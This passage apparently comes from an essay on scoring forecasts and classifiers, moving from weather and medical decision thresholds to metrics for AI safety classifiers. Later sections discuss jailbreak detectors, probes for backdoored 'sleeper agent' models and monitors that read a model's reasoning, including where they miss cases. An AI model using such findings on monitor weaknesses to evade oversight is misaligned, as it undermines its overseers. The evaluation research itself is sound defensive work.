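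Hu then recalibrated the models by temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. The best constant for Llama was 9.0, which turns a stated 99% into 62%. Scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no decisions, because it never moves a probability across 50%. It also kept the items in the same order of confidence, so human review helped exactly as much as before.

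A company could change the balance between false alarms and misses by moving the threshold. Hu concludes that the choice of model determines this balance, which is true if temperature scaling is the only correction. One of the study's results suggests that moving the threshold might help. "Flag" was option A in the prompt, and when Hu made it option B, Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests worded to look dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 3%. Much of Llama's apparent inability to recognize harmless requests was therefore a bias toward option A.

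Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's is 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, and OLMo has the opposite pattern, with 0.31 and 0.06. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) likewise found much higher calibration error for patients who had a condition than for those who did not, however many bins it used. These figures are useful for spotting a model that fails on one class, but they do not isolate miscalibration. A model that gives every request a 20% chance of being harmful, when 20% are, is perfectly calibrated. But on the harmful requests alone, it is 80% confident in "harmless" and always wrong, so its ECE there is 0.8.

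Four dedicated safety classifiers, tested on six of the benchmarks, had lower false alarm rates and ECE than the average for general-purpose models. Their miss rates ranged from 11% for WildGuard to 50% for ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm. Part of the comparison is biased in their favor, because WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names.

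Calibration on a half-harmful test set does not carry over to ordinary traffic, because precision falls with the base rate. If the base rate drops to 1 in 1,000 and nothing else changes, fewer than 1 in 100 of the items that a recalibrated moderator rates at 90% will be harmful. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities, but the ECE from the test does not show that a correction is needed.

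The low base rate also affects Hu's cost comparison. When 1% of content is harmful and both kinds of mistake count equally, OLMo does best of the six models, with about 0.10 errors per item. Gilbert's constant "no", which here means never flagging anything, would do better than all six, with 0.01 errors per item.

### Language models that say they are sure

Reports on new language models still rarely include calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the model reports it examined gave results on dozens of benchmarks but none for calibration.

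*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models' stated confidence in their answers with how often those answers were right. On average, stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but this nine-point gap combined overconfidence and underconfidence. In one task, models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, the estimate was 34% and the real chance was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, the estimate was 81% and the real chance was 92%. Subtracting nine points from every estimate would have made the 20-year estimates less accurate.

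People are most likely to accept an answer unchecked when it is given with 90% confidence or more. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) examined such answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The models answered 41 finance and insurance questions three times each by searching a folder that held either only the relevant documents or many irrelevant ones as well.

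| Model | Folder | Answers at 90–100% | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Everything | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | Everything | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

The gap for GPT-5.6-sol may be smaller than it looks. Sánchez found that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as a different date format. Asking each question three times also provides less evidence than asking 123 different questions would. Across six models, 72% of wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80%, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

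When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, including the 21 that the grader marked wrong. Relabeling "98%" as "83%" would make those answers well calibrated on average, but a reviewer would still have little idea which ones to check. Fable 5 gave 26 answers a confidence below 90%, including 8 of its 13 mistakes.

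## Setting the weight of a miss against a false alarm

Even when a probability is well calibrated, someone still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. A 5% chance of a tornado may justify moving hospital patients away from the windows but not evacuating a city. The Peirce score and threshold-weighted squared error each imply an answer, but neither accounts for how bad a miss or a false alarm would be for the person who has to act.

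### Acting when the probability exceeds C/L

Suppose protection against an event costs C whether or not the event occurs, and an event without protection causes a loss of L. If the event has probability r, doing nothing costs rL on average, so protection is worth buying when r is greater than C/L.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this cost-loss model to the early twentieth century and lists estimates of C/L from real decisions, including 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for protecting orchards, 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. All are far below the 50% threshold that classifiers often use by default.

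The ratio also determines how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Someone with perfect foresight would pay C before each event and nothing at other times. Compared with that, a false alarm wastes C, and a miss costs an extra L − C. One miss is therefore as bad as (L − C)/C false alarms, which is 19 when C/L is 5% and 999 when it is 0.1%.

If protection is partly effective, L should include only the loss it prevents. Sandbags that cost $50 and prevent half of $1,000 in flood damage are worth using when the chance of flooding is above 10%, not 5%.

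### What Finley's forecasts were worth

Peirce's 1884 reply to Finley included a second formula, for the average profit per forecast:

(profit from a hit × a − loss from a false alarm × b) / n.

Murphy thinks Peirce's formula was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. In the cost-loss model, taking protective action costs C and prevents a loss L if the event occurs. A hit therefore saves L − C and a false alarm costs C, so Peirce's formula gives the average saving compared with never acting.

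Suppose a railroad ran through all eighteen of Finley's districts and lost $1,000 whenever a tornado struck a district where it had not secured its trains. If securing them cost $50, following Finley would have saved $950 on each of his 28 correct tornado forecasts and wasted $50 on each of his 72 false alarms, for a net saving of $23,000, or $8.21 per forecast.

To compare users with different costs, Richardson divides the saving by the most that anyone could have saved:

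relative economic value = (cost of best constant policy − cost with forecasts) / (cost of best constant policy − cost with perfect forecasts).

The best constant policy is to always act or never act, whichever is cheaper. A value of 1 means the forecasts were as useful as perfect ones, and a negative value means the user should have ignored them. The table shows the railroad's total costs at three prices for securing the trains, with the cheapest realistic choice in bold.

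| Cost of securing trains | C/L | Never act | Always act | Follow Finley | Perfect forecasts | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5% | $51,000 | **$14,015** | $23,500 | $255 | −0.69 |
| $50 | 5% | $51,000 | $140,150 | **$28,000** | $2,550 | 0.47 |
| $400 | 40% | **$51,000** | $1,121,200 | $63,000 | $20,400 | −0.39 |

Finley's forecasts save money only if C/L is between 0.85% and 28%, because a tornado followed 0.85% of his "no tornado" forecasts and 28% of his "tornado" forecasts. Below that range, the railroad should secure its trains even when he forecasts no tornado, and above it, the railroad should leave them alone even when he forecasts one. The relative value is highest when C/L equals the base rate, where it equals his Peirce score of 0.52. Richardson shows that this holds for any yes-or-no forecast, so the Peirce score measures a forecast's value only to users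 whose C/L equals the base rate, who benefit most.

Modern forecasts can also be useful to only a narrow range of users. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in the winter of 2001–02. For users with a C/L of about 30%, ECMWF's single forecast provided up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but it gave no benefit to users with a C/L below 20% or above 60%. Probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble were more valuable to every user and helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a suitable threshold.

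These values can be too high. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value* notes that evaluators often calculate the value with the best threshold for each user in hindsight, while real users must choose one from past performance. The baseline may also be too easy to beat. According to Murphy, a writer named Nichols argued in 1890 that forecasts should be compared with what people already learn from experience and weather signs. A station master who watched the sky might have gained less from Finley's forecasts than the table suggests.

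Combining places with different climates inflates the value further. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show this for several scores using two imaginary islands, and expect the same of economic value. Suppose it rains on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, and a forecaster knows only these two figures. For a user with a C/L of 50%, the forecasts have zero relative value on each island separately, but a relative value of 0.8 if the evaluator combines the islands, because no single constant policy suits both. Some of the value of Finley's forecasts may likewise have come from knowing which districts had the most tornadoes.

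### The Brier score as an average over users

The cost-loss model also shows whose interests the Brier score represents. Take a user who acts when the probability exceeds t, and measure costs in units of L. A false alarm then costs this user t, and a miss costs 1 − t. If r is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not, then

(r − y)² = 2 × ∫₀¹ (cost of the forecast to a user with threshold t) dt.

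The two possible outcomes can be checked separately:

- **No event:** everyone with a threshold below r acts needlessly and pays t. Twice the integral of t from 0 to r is r².
- **Event:** everyone with a threshold of r or more fails to act and loses 1 − t. Twice the integral of 1 − t from r to 1 is (1 − r)².

The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss to a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Only 1% of these imaginary users have thresholds below 1%, and half have thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Few of the real decisions Richardson lists fit this pattern.

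Suppose 10 of 100,000 requests are harmful. One classifier gives 1,000 requests, including all 10 harmful ones, a 1% chance of being harmful and gives the rest 0%. Another gives every request a 0.01% chance. Both are perfectly calibrated. A company that loses 1,000 times as much from a missed harmful request as from a review should review anything above 0.1%. With the first classifier, it would review 1,000 requests and catch all 10 harmful ones. With the second, it would review nothing and miss all 10. Those misses would cost ten times as much as the 1,000 reviews, but the first classifier's Brier score is only 1% lower than the second's.

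Richardson gives an example from five-day ensemble forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day. Rain that heavy occurred in 2% of cases. The forecasts' Brier score was only 6% better than that of a constant forecast of the base rate, but the users who benefited most, those with low cost-loss ratios, received about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

A different score would give them more weight. As Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, explain, every proper score for a yes-or-no event averages the same costs over thresholds, and the scores differ only in how they weight each threshold. The log score, which is the usual training score for classifiers, charges −ln r when the event occurs and −ln(1 − r) when it does not. Its weight at threshold t is

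1 / (t(1 − t)).

With this weight, the penalties for misses add up to the integral of 1/t from r to 1, which is −ln r. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 1,001 at 0.1%, so a user who acts at 0.1% counts about 250 times as much as one who acts at 50%. The threshold ranges from 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 50% each get about the same total weight. In the example with 100,000 requests, the first classifier's log score is 45% lower than the second's.

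The log score gives users who act only at 99.9% the same extra weight as users with low thresholds, so it still isn't tailored to the latter. It also has no upper limit. If one of the requests that the first classifier rated at 0% had been harmful, the classifier's average log score would have been infinite, although the company would have caught 9 of the 10 harmful requests.

### Showing every threshold at once

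Instead of choosing weights, an evaluator can plot the average cost at each threshold. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who used similar plots in 1977. The area under each forecaster's curve is half the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good for every user in the cost-loss model and under every proper score.

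We can compare Finley in the same way with the imaginary rival who caught all 51 tornadoes but raised 1,000 false alarms. At threshold t, Finley's total loss is 72t + 23(1 − t), and the rival's is 1,000t. The curves cross at 2.4%. Users with thresholds below 2.4% should follow the rival, those between 2.4% and 28% should follow Finley, and those above 28% should never act. Finley has the better Brier score and the rival has the better Peirce score, but the diagram shows which users each ranking suits.

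Ehm and colleagues compared professional forecasters' probabilities of a US recession with those of a statistical model over 186 quarters. The professionals had lower losses at every threshold, and the evidence for this was clearest at low thresholds. They had the advantage of information from the current quarter that the model didn't have.

Such clear results may be uncommon. In an artificial data set with ten forecasters and 21 events, only 3 of the 45 pairs had one forecaster who was at least as good as the other at every threshold. Forecaster 3 had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each beat all the rest at some thresholds. With so few events, chance could easily explain some of these changes in ranking.

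### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers use a similar plot to decide whether a test or prediction model is worth using. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted a method that would take account of clinical consequences but need only the data on which researchers had tested the model. They measure net benefit:

net benefit = a/n − (b/n) × t/(1 − t).

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) point out in *Decision curve analysis revisited* that net benefit is Peirce's profit formula divided by the profit from a hit. It requires only the ratio of the harm of a false alarm to the harm of a miss, which follows from the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary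 biopsy subtracts a quarter of the credit for a detected cancer.

At a threshold of 5%, Finley's 72 false alarms offset 3.8 of his 28 hits, so his warnings are worth as much as 24.2 hits with no false alarms. At a threshold of 28%, the false alarms offset all the hits.

Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. The plot can show which model is better when other measures leave the question open. In an example from *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, one of two prostate cancer models was better at separating men with cancer from men without it, but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose a model from those two facts alone, but can compare the models' net benefit, which reflects both, at the threshold where the doctor would order a biopsy.

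Rousson and Zumbrunn used data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. They found that a cutoff of 30.6% gave the highest Peirce score, then calculated the net benefit of using that cutoff for doctors with other treatment thresholds. As a doctor's threshold moved away from 30.6%, the net benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one. When doctors instead applied their own thresholds to the same model's probabilities, the net benefit was higher than under either of those policies for thresholds from about 15% to 50%.

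### Tiered warnings with a fixed risk

Taggart and colleagues extend the cost-loss model to services with several levels of warning. The service chooses one threshold probability, t, and gives each level a weight, w, for its importance. The penalty is (1 − t)w for each level that the forecast wrongly falls short of and tw for each level that it wrongly reaches. The best rule is to issue the highest warning whose conditions have a probability greater than t of being met.

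Their example has a warning for more than 50 mm of rain in a day, with a weight of 1, and one for more than 100 mm, with a weight of 4. With t at 25%, a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm, and the penalties are

| | Up to 50 mm | 50–100 mm | Over 100 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| **Heavy rain warning** | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| **Very heavy rain warning** | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

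These penalties, unlike the Gerrity score's, don't depend on how often each category occurs, so forecasters know them in advance. The Gerrity score favored the label "dangerous" for the earlier request that was 95% likely to be harmless, 3% likely to be borderline and 2% likely to be dangerous. With a fixed threshold of 4%, the best label is "borderline", because the request has a 5% chance of being at least borderline but only a 2% chance of being dangerous.

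Taggart and colleagues tested the rain warnings on two years of one-day forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They compared an automated system with the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand. The penalties below are totals over 78,713 cases, calculated from the published counts.

| | Automated | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 mm of rain with no warning | 296 | 178 |
| Very heavy rain warnings | 48 | 219 |
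| Very heavy rain correctly warned of (114 cases) | 27 | 65 |
| Penalty for misses | 483.0 | 280.5 |
| Penalty for false alarms | 72.3 | 286.8 |
| **Total penalty** | **555.3** | **567.3** |

When a miss counts 3 times as much as a false alarm, the two systems' totals are too close to separate statistically, but the systems make very different mistakes. For these sets of warnings, raising that weight above about 3.2 reverses the ranking. The official warnings are clearly better for someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

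Both systems could have done better by correcting their probabilities. The official forecasts scored best with a warning threshold of 34%, and the automated ones with a threshold of 16%, which means the official forecasts overstated the risk and the automated ones understated it. After these corrections, the official forecasts were slightly ahead.

With equal level weights, the rare, most dangerous level would barely affect the average. Taggart and colleagues suggest dividing each level's weight by its base rate when nobody can estimate the harm. This uses rarity as a proxy for harm, as equitable scores do, but it changes only how much each level contributes to the total, so the probability needed for a warning stays at t.

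A service can also reduce the penalty for a missed warning when the rain only just exceeds the warning level, so that 51 mm of rain without a warning counts less than 90 mm. The best rule for issuing warnings then depends on how far the rain might exceed the level as well as on the chance that it will, which makes the rule harder to explain to the public.

### When nobody knows the costs

All these methods need at least a rough idea of how bad each mistake is. Murphy reports that Clayton, who verified the Blue Hill forecasts, pointed out in 1891 how hard it was to put the consequences in dollars. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that in most applications profit and loss are unknown and impossible to measure.

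A miss and a false alarm may also cause different kinds of harm. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* describes surgeons who must decide whether to remove a prostate patient's seminal vesicles before they know whether the cancer has spread there. Leaving them in risks a recurrence, while removing them risks long-term incontinence. Patients can reasonably disagree about which risk is worse.

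Richardson answers that people can set a threshold without putting a price on anything, just by stating the probability at which they would stop accepting the risk and choose protection. Someone who especially fears a large loss will choose a threshold lower than C/L, and the same formulas apply. This works for a patient making a personal decision, but less well for a public service, where false alarms and misses may harm different people.

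People can often agree on a range of thresholds more easily than on a single one. *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* uses 10% to 40%, because hardly any man would choose a biopsy if his risk were below 10%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. A missed cancer is then 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold and 2.3 times as bad at 30%. A range may be enough for a decision. If people's thresholds for the railroad ranged from 3% to 25%, they would all choose Finley over the rival, but if they ranged from 1% to 5%, people would have to settle their disagreement first.

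If even a range is too controversial, an evaluator can look for a system that is at least as good as the others at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues recommend Murphy diagrams, which plot each system's score across all thresholds, when forecasts serve many communities or when costs are unknown or confidential. If the curves cross, the diagram shows which system does better at each threshold, but someone still has to choose between them. Ehm and colleagues also agree with the economist Andrew Patton that anyone who pays forecasters by results should announce a specific score beforehand.

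The weight is harder to set for catastrophes because there may be no agreed upper limit on L, the loss from a miss. If a review costs $100 and a missed case could do $1 billion of damage, the threshold for review is a probability of 1 in 10 million. If the damage could reach $100 billion, the threshold is 1 in a billion. No realistic test could show whether probabilities this small are accurate. Even 10,000 cases without an event are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the higher of these thresholds. As L grows without limit, the model justifies acting at any probability above zero, so it no longer helps in choosing between forecasting systems.

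One option is to set a hard limit on misses, such as 1% of events, and then choose the system with the fewest false alarms. This avoids explicitly assigning a weight to a catastrophic miss, but the limit still implies one. The people who set the limit should know that weight, though they may well agree with it. If meeting the limit requires 5,000 more reviews to catch one more harmful request, they are treating that miss as at least as bad as 5,000 false alarms.

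Limits on both kinds of mistake can also encourage bad decisions. Taggart and colleagues describe how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims each year for a hit rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40% for fire weather warnings in each region. They calculate that an ideal forecaster could start the year by warning whenever the chance of dangerous conditions was above roughly 30%. But suppose that, late in the year, a region has 30 hits, 6 misses and 24 false alarms, for a hit rate of 83% and a false alarm ratio of 44%. The forecaster could miss the next six events and still meet the hit rate target, but would need six more hits with no false alarms to meet the false alarm target. The best way to meet both targets is then to warn only when dangerous fire weather is almost certain.

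## Safety classifiers: what the headline metric leaves out

Companies use safety classifiers to screen what people ask an AI system and what it answers. Harmful requests can be much rarer than Finley's tornadoes, yet developers often describe a classifier with a single number. The same classifier can look excellent or terrible depending on the metric and how many harmless requests the test included.

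### One filter, eight scores

Suppose a filter screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates, based on automated labels, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with one of its models would break the company's harassment policy.

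The next table shows eight scores for the filter and who could use each one.

| Score | Value | Who it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | someone who thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad |
| Hit rate | 90% | someone who wants to know how much harm gets through |
| False alarm rate | 1% | a user who wants to know how often the filter stops harmless requests |
| Precision | 0.9% | a reviewer who reads the flags, or a company that might suspend accounts because of them |
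| Threat score | 0.009 | researchers ranking filters on one fixed set of requests |
| F1 | 0.018 | the same researchers, since it gives the same ranking |
| Peirce score | 0.89 | someone who thinks one miss is as bad as 9,999 false alarms |
| Hit rate × true negative rate | 0.891 | researchers comparing filters on populations with different base rates |

If flagging a harmless request were as bad as missing a harmful one, it would be better to switch the filter off, because flagging nothing is 99.99% accurate. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged request would need 168 hours to read them all and would find a harmful one about every 112 minutes. An ordinary user might barely notice the filter, since it lets through 99 of every 100 harmless requests.

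F1 is low here because harmful requests are rare. A filter with the same hit rate and false alarm rate has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set in which half the requests are harmful. A developer who reports only that figure gives readers very little information about how the filter will perform in use. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that check AI reasoning as well as answers, reports false alarm and miss rates separately but still describes F1 as "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". That may be fair for ranking classifiers on the benchmark, but their F1 scores would be different on ordinary traffic.

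None of the eight scores can determine which of two filters to use. Suppose a second filter catches 80% of harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Its F1 is 0.14, almost eight times the first filter's, but its Peirce score is lower, at 0.80. The first filter catches ten more harmful requests but raises about 9,000 more false alarms, or about 900 for each extra harmful request caught. That might still be worthwhile if a flag only led to another automatic check.

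Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such an arrangement. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more. More false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there doesn't by itself cause a refusal. If the filter in the example passed its 10,089 flags to a second stage that also had a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and the two made unrelated mistakes, the system would end up with 81 hits and 100 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 45%, but there would be nine more misses.

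### The area under the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random scores. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

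The area under the ROC curve is a reasonable measure of how well a filter separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and it doesn't depend on the base rate or the choice of threshold. But it averages the hit rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%, weighting each equally. Half the weight goes to false alarm rates above 50%, where the filter would stop most harmless requests. False alarm rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

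Two invented filters show how misleading this can be:

- **Filter A** catches nothing until its false alarm rate reaches 1%, and everything after that. Its area is 0.99.
- **Filter B** catches 90% of harmful requests with no false alarms, but can't tell the other 10% from harmless ones. Its area is 0.95.

A company that could tolerate 500 false alarms per million requests would catch none of the 100 harmful requests with classifier A and at least 90 with classifier B.

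Real classifiers have a milder form of this problem. Anthropic researchers built classifiers to detect "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave badly when a certain trigger appears. One had an area under the ROC curve near 99%. The table shows its hit rate at three false alarm rates, and what those rates would mean for the million requests if they held there.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
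|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 26 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 89% | 89 | 9,999 |
| 5% | 97% | 97 | 49,995 |

The classifier would miss three-quarters of cases at the strictest of these settings, which readers can't tell from the area of 99%. Loosening the setting from 0.1% to 1% adds about 140 false alarms for each extra case caught, and loosening it from 1% to 5% adds about 5,400.

Researchers therefore usually advise reporting the hit rate at fixed low false alarm rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic scales so that the low end is visible. Researchers who study privacy attacks adopted this practice earlier. Suppose an attacker can tell with certainty that one person in 1,000 was in a model's training data, and has to guess about everyone else. The area under the ROC curve is 0.5005, almost the same as the 0.5 for random guessing, though the attack would matter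 a great deal to the people it exposed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar argument by Carlini and colleagues and applies it to safety classifiers.

Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many harmless requests. A filter with a 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag, on average, 0.5 of every 500 harmless requests. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless requests with none flagged, though these are much easier to collect than harmful ones.

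### Hit rates at 1% and 5%

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that search a model's internal activity for signs of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's safety training. They also tested a simple baseline that measures how unusual a prompt's text is. The chat models they used were small and old by current standards. The table gives results for Llama-2, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak prompts.

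| Detector | Area under the curve | Hit rate, 1% setting | Hit rate, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 22.0% | 69.7% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9% | 48.8% |
| Unusual text | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |

The baseline's area under the ROC curve is barely better than guessing, but at the 1% setting it catches more prompts than MTK and HiddenDetect do, with fewer false alarms. It catches every prompt in one family and only about a tenth of the others, so its average rank is poor even though it detects some prompts with very high confidence.

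On Llama-3, MTK had the largest area under the curve in the study, 0.962, but its hit rate was only 17.4% at a 1% false alarm rate. The linear probe had a smaller area, 0.938, but its hit rate at 1% was 41.6%, the highest for any of the four internal detectors on any model. At a 5% false alarm rate, MTK had the higher hit rate, 74% compared with 68% for the probe. A developer choosing between them needs to know what false alarm rate is acceptable for the service.

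The hit rate at a fixed false alarm rate is still an average over kinds of harmful request. At the 5% false alarm setting on Llama-3, MTK caught only 1 of the 500 prompts in one family, although its area under the curve for that family was 0.918. A small change in threshold can also change the hit rate sharply. For the same family on Llama-2, MTK's hit rate rose from 11% to 100% as the false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Averages over the twelve families also give a family with 19 prompts as much weight as one with 500.

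The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless requests the developer used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on curated instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. MTK's false alarm rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. On Llama-2, MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreaks with a false alarm rate of 5% on the curated instructions but 23.6% on real users' prompts. With the threshold reset on real users' prompts, it caught 57% of jailbreaks.

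Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the false alarm rate on prompts similar to those in actual use, and reporting the hit rate separately for each family of jailbreaks. They also repeated MTK's test with different random sets of the examples it compares prompts with. On one model, the hit rate for a single family ranged from 0% to 100%, while the average area changed little.

### A product of two rates

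In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed another replacement for F1. They work at OpenAI and wanted to compare how easily a monitor can detect misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning. Their score, g-mean², is

g-mean² = hit rate × true negative rate = H(1 − F),

where H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. It is the square of the geometric mean of the two success rates.

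It repairs two faults in F1, both of which come from F1's dependence on the base rate. When 99.9% of cases are bad, a monitor that always flags has an F1 of 0.999, but its g-mean² is 0 because it never clears a harmless case. And a monitor with a hit rate and a true negative rate of 99% has an F1 of 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time but 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time, so the safer model looks harder to monitor. The g-mean² is 0.98 for both. (*CoT monitorability*, a blog post explaining the metric, gives 0.33 for the rarely misbehaving model, but the post's own formula gives 0.66.)

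The Peirce score already had both of these advantages. The two scores are closely related:

H(1 − F) = (H − F) + F(1 − H).

G-mean² exceeds the Peirce score by the false alarm rate times the miss rate. This difference is only 0.001 for the filter in the million-request example, but it matters much more for weak monitors. A monitor that flags a random share q of cases has a hit rate and a false alarm rate that both equal q, so its Peirce score is always 0, while its g-mean² is q(1 − q).

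| Share flagged at random | Peirce score | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

G-mean² is not equitable, because different ways of guessing receive different scores. Guan and colleagues note that a random monitor would score 0.25, but this is true only if it flags half of all cases. A monitor that caught 20% of misbehavior and never raised a false alarm would score 0.20, lower than a coin toss, even though all its flags would be correct. Readers can't tell whether a monitor with a g-mean² below about 0.25 has any skill unless they also know how often it flags cases.

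Multiplying the rates also hides the balance between them. The blog post points out that a monitor with a 64% hit rate and no false alarms scores the same as one whose hit rate and true negative rate are both 80%, and warns that missing 36% of misbehavior might be unacceptable. When harmful requests are rare, however, the second monitor may be the worse choice. Among the million requests, it would catch 16 more harmful ones but raise almost 200,000 false alarms.

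Like the Peirce score, g-mean² gives a lot of weight to each hit when events are rare. In the million-request example, one more hit raises it as much as removing about 11,000 false alarms. The score is better suited to comparing models, which was Guan and colleagues' aim, than to choosing a threshold for a service. In one type of test they had no sound way to define harmless cases, so they set the true negative rate to 1, which reduces the score to the hit rate. They built a separate set of harmless examples to check that the monitor wasn't flagging everything.

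### Fourteen guard models ranked by hit rate

Many companies use guard models, which are language models or smaller text classifiers built to label text as safe or unsafe. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard adapted to one local language setting, explains that these models usually give only the label, so an evaluator has no score from which to draw a curve. Unless the evaluator recovers a score from the probability that the model gives to the first word of its answer, each guard has just one hit rate and one false alarm rate. *TWGuard* reports the false alarm rate because false alarms annoyed users and raised maintenance costs when its team ran guards.

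*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports both rates for Llama Guard 3, Meta's widely used safety classifier. It caught 85% of a curated set of violations, with a 9% false alarm rate. It caught only 54% of malicious instructions aimed at AI agents, with a 10% false alarm rate. If the first pair of rates held for the million requests, the classifier would catch 85 of the 100 harmful ones and stop about 90,000 harmless ones.

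Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 guards on 79,331 prompts and ranked them by hit rate. They argue that missing harmful content is more dangerous than flagging safe content. All 35,938 harmless prompts in their test set come from one of its four sources. The other three contain only harmful prompts, so every guard has a precision of 100% there.

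Harsh and colleagues don't list false alarm rates, but anyone can work them out. For a guard that answers only yes or no, the area under the ROC curve is the average of the hit rate and the true negative rate, so

false alarm rate = hit rate + 1 − 2 × area.

The table applies this to some of the guards. The last row is an imaginary guard that flags everything.

| Guard | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Peirce score | Rank by hit rate | Rank by Peirce score |
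|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84% | 46% | 0.38 | 1 | 7 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% | 0.46 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 74% | 33% | 0.41 | 3 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% | 0.44 | 5 | 2 |
| DynaGuard | 67% | 24% | 0.43 | 6 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% | 0.34 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% | 0.22 | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% | 0.18 | 13 | 12 |
| *Flags everything* | 100% | 100% | 0 | – | – |

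A guard that flags everything would rank first by hit rate, as in the forecaster's dilemma. Its F1 on this test set is 0.71, higher than that of 8 of the 14 real guards.

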